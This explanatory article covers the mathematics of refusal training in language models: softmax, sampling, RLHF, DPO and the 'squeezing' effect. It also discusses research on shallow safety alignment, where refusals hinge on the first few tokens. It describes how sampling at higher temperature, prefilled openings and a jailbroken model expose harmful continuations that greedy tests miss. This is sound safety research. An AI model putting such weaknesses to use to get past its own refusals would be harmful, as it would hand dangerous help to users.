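# Why refusal training can hide harmful answers without removing them from a language model's output distribution

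## Tokens, logits and refusal training

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A well-trained assistant usually responds to a harmful request with a short refusal. However, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text at every step, and a user who sees only the refusal cannot tell how much probability the other continuations kept. Refusal training can make a harmful answer improbable without making it impossible, and the knowledge behind the answer can remain in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

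### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the last component of the network as a linear layer that maps the network's internal representation onto this vocabulary. The layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

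A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give for it, with slightly different symbols, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which equals 1 unless someone changes it. The full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution for the text so far.

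If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, the softmax at temperature 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 flattens the distribution to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.001. Temperature changes the probabilities but not the tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the most probable token. A token's rank therefore doesn't determine its probability, and the second-ranked token may have a probability of 49 percent or one in a million.

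The softmax gives every token a probability above zero because the exponential function is always positive. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) makes this point about unrealistic continuations. Training can lower a token's logit until its probability is very small, but not zero. The practical effect depends on how small the remaining probability is. A continuation with a probability of one in a trillion will in practice never appear, whereas one with a probability of one in ten thousand will appear regularly in a service that handles millions of requests.

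### Choosing the next token

A separate procedure called decoding chooses the next token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same request can differ from the first token onward.

Many systems sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues introduced this method. With a threshold of 0.9, the three-token example above loses its last token, because the first token has a probability of 0.87 and the first two together reach 0.98. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The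 third token can no longer appear, but only the decoding procedure has set its probability to zero, and the network's own distribution is unchanged.

Such truncation was meant to improve text quality. In experiments with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for high-probability text produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent passages. They traced the incoherence to a tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, that together were sampled too often. The nucleus usually held between one and a thousand tokens. A response sampled from far down that tail may therefore be neither a refusal nor a readable answer.

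### The probability of a whole response

A response is a sequence of tokens, and the chain rule of probability gives the probability of the sequence. For a request $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the request and all the tokens before it. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Almost any exact wording of a long response is improbable, including the wording that greedy decoding produces.

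The probability that a model refuses a request is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that amount to a refusal. Likewise, the query risk, which is the probability that one sampled response to a given request is harmful, is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful responses. A harmful answer can be worded in so many ways that this total can be large enough to matter even when each wording is extremely unlikely.

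A model's possible responses form a tree. Each token leads to a new branch, and the next-token distribution can differ greatly between neighbouring branches. Refusals tend to begin with a stock phrase, the refusal opening, such as "I cannot". If the first token of that phrase has a probability of 0.97, greedy decoding takes the refusing branch every time. The other 3 percent of the probability belongs to branches that greedy decoding never reaches, some of which may be refusals in different words.

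Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A, so its response has a probability of at most 0.24, while the best response starting with B has a probability of 0.36. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the most probable sequence overall is not computationally feasible for current networks.

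### Base models and aligned models

Developers first pretrain the network by adjusting its weights so that it predicts each next token well in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's illustration, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a model with instruction training names Paris. An aligned model is the same network after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Three methods account for much of that training.

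Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example conversations, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. For safety, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals, and each update raises the probability of the tokens in the example response.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people, or now often other models, choose the better of two responses. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty limits how far the language model's output distribution moves from its starting point.

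Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

Developers combine these methods in different orders. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and then merge several specialist models into one. According to the book, the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Claims about how "safety training" changes a model's output distribution therefore rest largely on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

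The penalty in RLHF needs a measure of distance between two distributions, and so does any comparison of a base model with its aligned version. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the aligned model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.95, the base model gives it 0.10, and all other tokens are grouped into one alternative. The divergence of the aligned distribution from the base distribution is then 0.95 × ln(9.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.056), or about 1.99. If the two models give a token at a later position probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, the divergence is only about 0.005. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them in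 the first case gives 2.38.

A language model produces a distribution at every position, so researchers can compute this number token by token and see where in a response training changed the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) does this and introduces the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes the distribution mainly over the first few tokens.

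### How researchers test for harmful responses

A typical safety test has a fixed set of harmful requests and a judge, usually another language model, that scores each response. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests that, under stated conditions, get a response the judge scores as harmful. Two test sets are common in research on refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built the set now known as HEx-PHI from the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request and a scoring guide, and only a score of 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate. Later papers do not all use the same version. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports 330 requests, while *Preserving Fairness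 and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports 300 in 10 categories, so it helps to check the number of requests before comparing rates.

The second set, StrongREJECT, comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 requests in six categories, including illegal goods, disinformation and violence. The researchers kept only requests that the major providers' models refused at the time and that had a checkable answer, one that a person with internet access could write within an hour. Their judge gives three marks, for refusal (0 or 1), specificity and convincingness (1 to 5 each, rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and combines them as

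$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a response that does not refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces the instructions to the judge, under which a response with no specific helpful information counts as a refusal. Warnings and disclaimers generally do not lower the score.

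This design addresses the common error of counting every response that is not a refusal as harmful. An earlier paper reported a 43 percent success rate for one method of bypassing GPT-4's safeguards, but Souly and colleagues got mostly vacuous or incoherent text when they tried to reproduce it. They also compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. A simple search for refusal phrases overrated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own judge, which followed the scoring guide, overrated it by 0.01.

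Keyword matching can also miss unsafe responses. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1 percent of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The paper's judge model agreed well with a human annotator on 185 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judge models better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

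The result also depends on the cut-off that turns a graded score into a verdict and on which text the judge receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts a StrongREJECT score of 0.75 or more as harmful. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gave the judge only the request and the final response, so its scores would not reflect harmful material in those steps.

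### What one refusal leaves open

Test results also depend on the decoding method. To reduce randomness, Qi, Zeng and colleagues set temperature and top-p to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, so they scored only one of the many possible responses to each request. Suppose two models both refuse all 330 requests under this procedure, but one gives the refusal opening a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.55. Both would have a harmful-response rate of zero. Under sampling, though, nearly half of the second model's responses would begin in some other way, and the test would not show whether those responses are harmful, evasive or refusals in different words.

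Refusal decisions can become less consistent at higher sampling temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful requests with different random seeds on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and found that the rate at which refusal decisions flipped rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a safeguard that decodes greedily first, returns that response if it is a refusal, and samples at high temperature only if it is not. This is useful only where the greedy and sampled responses can differ. The safeguard ensures that the user sees the refusal, but it does not change the model's output distribution.

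## How training lowers the probability of a harmful answer without erasing it

Refusal training changes a model's logits, and the softmax limits what such a change can do. Since finite logits always leave a token some probability, training can only make it improbable compared with the others. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, dividing one softmax probability by the other gives

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

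This ratio depends only on the temperature and the logits of the two tokens. If training raises the logit of a third token, both $i$ and $j$ lose probability, but their order and ratio stay the same.

### A worked example with three openings

Suppose the first token of a model's response to a harmful request can only be A, B or R. A and B begin compliant answers, and R begins a refusal. The base model gives A, B and R logits of 4, 3 and 2, so R has a probability of 0.09 and greedy decoding picks A.

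Training then adds 8 to R's logit and does not change the other two. R now has a probability of 0.9966, so greedy decoding always refuses. A and B share the remaining 0.0034, and A is still 2.7 times as probable as B.

| | A (complies) | B (complies) | R (refuses) | Top-p 0.95 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | A, B and R |
| After training, temperature 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.9966 | R |
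| After training, temperature 2 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.926 | R and A |

At temperature 1, about one in 300 samples from the trained model begins with A or B. The probability that at least one of 1,000 independent samples begins this way is 1 − 0.9966¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.97. At temperature 2, about 74 of 1,000 samples would begin with A or B.

Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes different openings at the two temperatures. At temperature 1, R alone passes the threshold, so top-p removes both compliant openings, and a safety test with these settings would find only openings that refuse. At temperature 2, R falls short of the threshold, so top-p also keeps A, which has a probability of 0.047 after rescaling, and removes only B. This assumes that the system applies the temperature before top-p.

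Some responses with a compliant opening may still turn out harmless, so the query risk in this example can be lower than 0.0034.

The probability of compliance after training depends on how far training raises R's logit. Before training, the odds of compliance (the probability of A or B divided by the probability of R) were about 10 to 1. Each unit added to R's logit divides those odds by $e$, or about 2.7. A shift of 16 would reduce the probability of compliance to about one in a million, and a shift of 30 to about one in a trillion. The size of the shift in a particular model can only be found by measuring it.

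### What supervised fine-tuning does to the logits

Real training rarely moves one logit by itself. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the effect of one training step in a simplified model where only the last layer learns. If the example response has token $y$ at this position, the logit of each token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[i = y] - p_i)$$

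where $\eta$ is the effective step size and $\mathbf{1}[i = y]$ equals 1 for token $y$ and 0 for all others. The logit of $y$ rises, and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's current probability. In the example, a step of size 1 towards R raises R's logit by 0.91 and lowers A's by 0.67 and B's by 0.24. A therefore loses some of its lead over B.

The steps also get smaller as the probability of R rises. Once it reaches 0.9966, a step raises R's logit by only 0.0034, about 270 times less than at the start. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals therefore loses most of its effect while the compliant openings still have some probability.

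The example conversations contain refusals and no harmful answers, so this method lowers the probability of harmful answers only indirectly. Ren and Sutherland measured this kind of indirect effect on small models from 2023 and 2024 (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters). They fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses from 5,000 conversations and tracked the probability of other responses to the same requests. The probability of the rejected responses rose slightly at first and later fell. They attribute the early rise to shared weights, since an update that makes one response more likely also makes similar text more likely.

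Preferred responses in the training set also kept becoming more probable after questions they did not answer. Ren and Sutherland connect this with hallucination. The same effect might make a refusal learned for one request more probable after other requests, including harmless ones.

### The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

RLHF rewards good responses and penalises distance from the starting model, and this combination has an exact solution. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference distribution over whole responses to one request, from the model before this stage. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$, and let $\beta$ be a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

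$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. To find the maximum, define a candidate distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

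Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference distribution and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and its divergence has its minimum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence.

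For two responses $a$ and $b$, the formula implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\, e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ = 0.5, a reward gap of 4 multiplies the ratio by $e^8$, or about 2,981, as adding 8 to a logit would. If A, B and R were complete responses and R's reward were 4 higher than A's and B's, R's optimal probability would again be 0.9966. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would halve the shift to 4 and reduce R's probability to 0.84, while lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would double the shift to 16.

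As long as rewards are finite, any response the reference model can produce remains possible at the optimum. If all harmful answers to a request earn the same low reward, their probabilities relative to one another do not change. The trained model would then produce harmful answers less often than the reference model, but those it did produce would have the same content.

Without the penalty, the optimum for reinforcement learning puts all probability on the highest-reward responses. Harmful answers would get zero probability, but so would every acceptable response with a slightly lower reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that researchers have seen it in practice make text less fluent and less varied. The penalty preserves variety, but it also leaves some probability on unwanted answers.

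Korbak and colleagues also describe a target distribution for absolute rules, such as never using a curse word, which gives every forbidden text a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts. This corresponds to giving forbidden texts a reward of minus infinity, and a softmax with finite logits cannot match it exactly. Discarding forbidden samples and drawing again can produce this distribution, but doesn't change the model's weights.

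### Where real training departs from this optimum

The derivation allows any distribution over responses, but training adjusts a network with a fixed architecture in a limited number of steps. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Training may also stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. A run stopped this way may end before the distribution matches the formula.

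The reward model is also imperfect because it only approximates human preferences, which differ between people. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 percent of the time. A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores a harmful answer too highly, that answer would keep more probability than the developers intended.

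Finally, the formula applies equally to all responses, but the algorithm scores only those the model generates during training. Qi and colleagues observe in their paper on shallow safety alignment that a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no penalty for what it would write after a different opening.

The Bayesian account also does not yet explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

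### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or redistribute them?

The optimal policy reweights responses the reference model could already produce. On this view, reinforcement learning redistributes probability among abilities the model already has. Researchers have tested this claim mostly on mathematics, coding and search tasks, where a program can check the answer. They compare pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only redistributes probability, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large $k$ stays level or falls.

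*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on the model Qwen3-14B, found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The change is small and comes from one model.

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for search agents built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best score in sixteen. The paper presents this as evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve. However, sixteen failures do not show that a model's chance of success is zero. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance of failing sixteen times in a row, and training could raise its success rate without adding anything that was absent before.

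The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model cannot solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this test is almost impossible for a trained model to pass on written answers, because a softmax model gives every finite text some probability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) instead considers whether complete solutions are common enough for training to find and reward them. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached some successful solutions. The paper also notes that this result depends on how many samples the researchers draw.

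*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A base model may be able to perform each step of a long solution and still almost never complete all of them. With 20 steps and a 70 percent success rate per step, it completes the solution less than once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. In practice, the trained model has a new ability, although training has only made existing steps more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when search, interaction or new information makes previously unreachable behaviour reachable.

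Refusal is an easy case in this debate because a base model can already write refusals, which occur in ordinary text. Training only has to make them more common after harmful requests, which does not require the model to lose the ability to write the harmful answer. The experiments on reasoning support this conclusion only by analogy, because they measure correct answers rather than harmful ones.

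### Direct preference optimization and the squeezing effect

DPO comes from the same penalised objective but trains on pairs of responses. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.02 to 0.001. The preferred response is now 50 times as probable as the rejected one instead of 5 times, so the loss improves. Yet both responses have become less likely, and about 0.07 of probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

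Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when this happens. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in weight space that raise each one fastest. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\,(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\,(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2)$$

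where $C$ is a positive constant. If the gradients point in very different directions, the preferred response gains and the rejected one loses, as intended. If they are similar enough, both responses move the same way. Both fall when the rejected response has the larger gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. When the preferred response has the larger gradient, both can rise, so an unsafe rejected answer may become more probable while the loss improves.

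Ren and Sutherland explain where a rejected token's probability goes. Training against a token reverses the logit update from supervised fine-tuning. The rejected token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. The most probable of these other tokens gets the largest increase, and after the softmax its probability can rise while all the others fall. They call this the squeezing effect and prove, for a simple classifier, that the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable other token always gains it.

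In the three-opening example, a step of size 1 that lowers the probability of B in the base model raises A from 0.665 to 0.858. It also lowers the refusal R from 0.090 to 0.065, although a developer who penalises B presumably wants more refusals. The same step in the trained model raises R from 0.9966 to 0.9990. B was already improbable there, and about two thirds of R's gain comes from A, which the step did not target. Squeezing can therefore help or harm safety, depending on which response was most probable before the step.

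The effect is strongest when the distribution is already concentrated and the rejected token is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland tested this with a toy classifier of 50 classes. Training against a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the top class and lowered that of all the others, including three that had been fairly probable. In language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they tracked the most probable token at each position of the preferred responses. Over eight passes through the DPO data, the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the preferred and rejected responses both became less probable.

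At the first token, the preferred and rejected responses follow the same text, so in the simplified model their effects on all other tokens cancel. The step raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. Squeezing appears once the two responses have diverged, but Ren and Sutherland leave the full interaction to later work.

The effect was smaller when the model was first fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, one judge model preferred this model's responses to those of the model trained the standard way in 69 percent of comparisons, and another did in 60 percent.

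Later work refined the explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs in models that handle images and text when the model already assigns a low probability to the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions of high curvature in the loss and proposes a training method that reduces movement along them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to a reinforcement learning method that trains on responses the model has just generated.

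### When training on refusals reduces refusals

DPO can shift probability from a preferred response to its opposite, even when the response is a single token. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on one request at a time, using one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

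This happens because training changes the whole network, not only its last layer. The last layer stores a vector for each token, and a token's logit measures how well that vector matches the network's internal state. DPO moves the state along the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. Because "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remaining difference can point towards the vector of an unrelated or opposite word.

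Razin and colleagues then tested refusal training itself on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two aligned models from 2024. They sampled two responses to each unsafe request and used DPO to favour refusals. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for over 70 percent of the requests, and in those cases DPO favoured one refusal over another. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests.

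When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5 percent of pairs whose two responses produced the least similar internal states, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also raised refusal rates, but by less. Razin and colleagues do not claim that the failure is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully for alignment. Their result shows that training with no goal except refusal can move probability towards harmful answers.

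### An answer with zero probability and an unchanged continuation

A low probability for a whole harmful answer does not show which tokens' probabilities training changed. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering any one of them lowers it. Training could make a 100-token answer 1,000 times less probable by making every token about 7 percent less probable, or by making the first token 1,000 times less probable and leaving the other 99 unchanged.

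Qi and colleagues give the extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. Suppose training sets the first token's probability to zero, while the model would still complete the answer with certainty after that token:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The complete answer has a probability of zero, although the probabilities of the later tokens, given the tokens before them, have not changed. In a real model, a first-token probability of one in a million has nearly the same effect. The answer would almost never appear in ordinary tests, but any response that began with $h_1$ would continue to the end of the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues therefore argue that safety training should also lower the probability of the remaining tokens after a harmful answer has begun.

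## How far into a response safety training reaches

Training could make a harmful answer improbable by lowering only the probability of its first token. To see how close real models come to this, researchers run a base model and its aligned version on the same text and compare their next-token distributions at each position. If the distributions differ mainly at the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues call the model's safety alignment shallow. Most of the evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, and later studies have repeated some of the experiments on newer models.

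### Base rank

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the earliest of these comparisons in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, before the term existed. They wanted to test the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, while alignment mostly teaches it a style of answering. They had an aligned model respond to a request by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and preceding tokens, sorted the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities, and looked up the aligned model's token. The token's place in that list is its base rank.

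A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, meaning both models would choose the same token. It is marginal if the base rank is 2 or 3, and shifted if the rank is greater than 3. Across 1,000 varied instructions, 77.7 percent of the aligned model's tokens were at unshifted positions, 14.5 percent at marginal ones, and 7.8 percent at shifted ones. For three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lin and colleagues put the shifted share slightly lower, at 5 to 7 percent. In two of those pairs, the aligned model had received only supervised fine-tuning.

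The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a response, such as "However", "Here" and "To". Words of refusal and apology, such as "cannot" and "sorry", also shifted often, but factual content mostly did not. In a response about the Chihuahua, for example, the breed's name, weight and length were unshifted. The two models' predictions also became more similar later in the response. The average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token, and towards the end the base model gave the aligned model's token a probability close to 1.

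Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) applied the same measure to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B in *Nudging* and found that the base model is uncertain at most shifted positions. On mathematics problems, the Llama-2-70B base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included over 80 percent of the shifted ones. Fei and colleagues then let a much smaller aligned model supply a token wherever the large base model was uncertain, about 10 percent of the output. On open-ended and safety-critical instructions, GPT-4o rated the results about as highly as those of the large aligned models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also found that instruction-tuned and base models disagree less as the response goes on.

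However, other kinds of training also shift only a small share of tokens. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same three classes to models trained on reasoning tasks. Supervised fine-tuning left the top-ranked token unchanged at 78.9 percent of positions and shifted 5.5 percent, close to the figures of Lin and colleagues. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged at 95.1 percent and shifted only 0.2 percent. The share of shifted tokens alone is therefore weak evidence about refusals.

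A token's probability can also change with little or no change in its rank. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks had changed the distribution most. At about 30 percent of them, the base and trained models had the same top token. At over 80 or 90 percent, depending on the training method, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three.

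A more important limitation for refusals is that base rank is measured only on the tokens the aligned model produced. If the model refuses, the comparison excludes the alternative continuations that would begin a harmful answer. A single shifted token at the start of a 300-token response is also only a third of a percent of its positions, even though that token may determine whether the model refuses or complies.

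### Base models that begin with a refusal

Aligned models begin their refusals so uniformly that researchers can test how much depends on the first words. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". On another set of harmful requests, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model, began with the same phrase.

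Qi and colleagues prefilled base models' responses with these refusal openings, which means they fixed the first tokens of each response and let the model continue from there. The table gives the resulting harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, in percent.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B (base) | Gemma-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
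| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

For comparison, the aligned versions had rates of 0 and 2.1 percent with no fixed opening, and 0 percent with any of the five.

Qi and colleagues attribute the result to pretraining. In ordinary text, a sentence that begins by declining something rarely goes on to provide it, so a base model has already learned how refusals continue. The longer openings worked better, probably because they leave fewer ways to continue without refusing. For example, a sentence that opens with an apology can continue in many ways, but adding "but I cannot" nearly always makes it a refusal.

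A base model whose response begins with a refusal is nearly as safe as an aligned model, but not equally safe, although the first version of the paper by Qi and colleagues described "I cannot fulfill" as enough to make them equal. When its responses began with those words, the base Llama-2-7B still gave harmful responses to 5.4 percent of the requests, or about 18 of 330, while its aligned version gave none.

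Harmful answers also tend to continue once they have begun. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, and measured the probability that base models assigned to each token of these responses. For both Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high, for refusals and harmful answers alike.

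The refusal-opening experiment shows that a developer could make a base model refuse most harmful requests by changing only the probabilities of its opening tokens. To find out whether actual safety training changed only the opening, researchers have to compare base and aligned models on text that is already harmful.

### KL divergence at each position

For this comparison, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers that neither model had written. They generated one for each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave the aligned model and the base model the same request and the same beginning of the harmful answer, and recorded each model's distribution for the next token. For request $x$ and harmful answer $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

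$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. At the first position, both models see only the request. At the twentieth, both see the request and 19 tokens of a harmful answer. Neither model generates any text, so the measurement covers a branch that the aligned model would almost never enter by itself.

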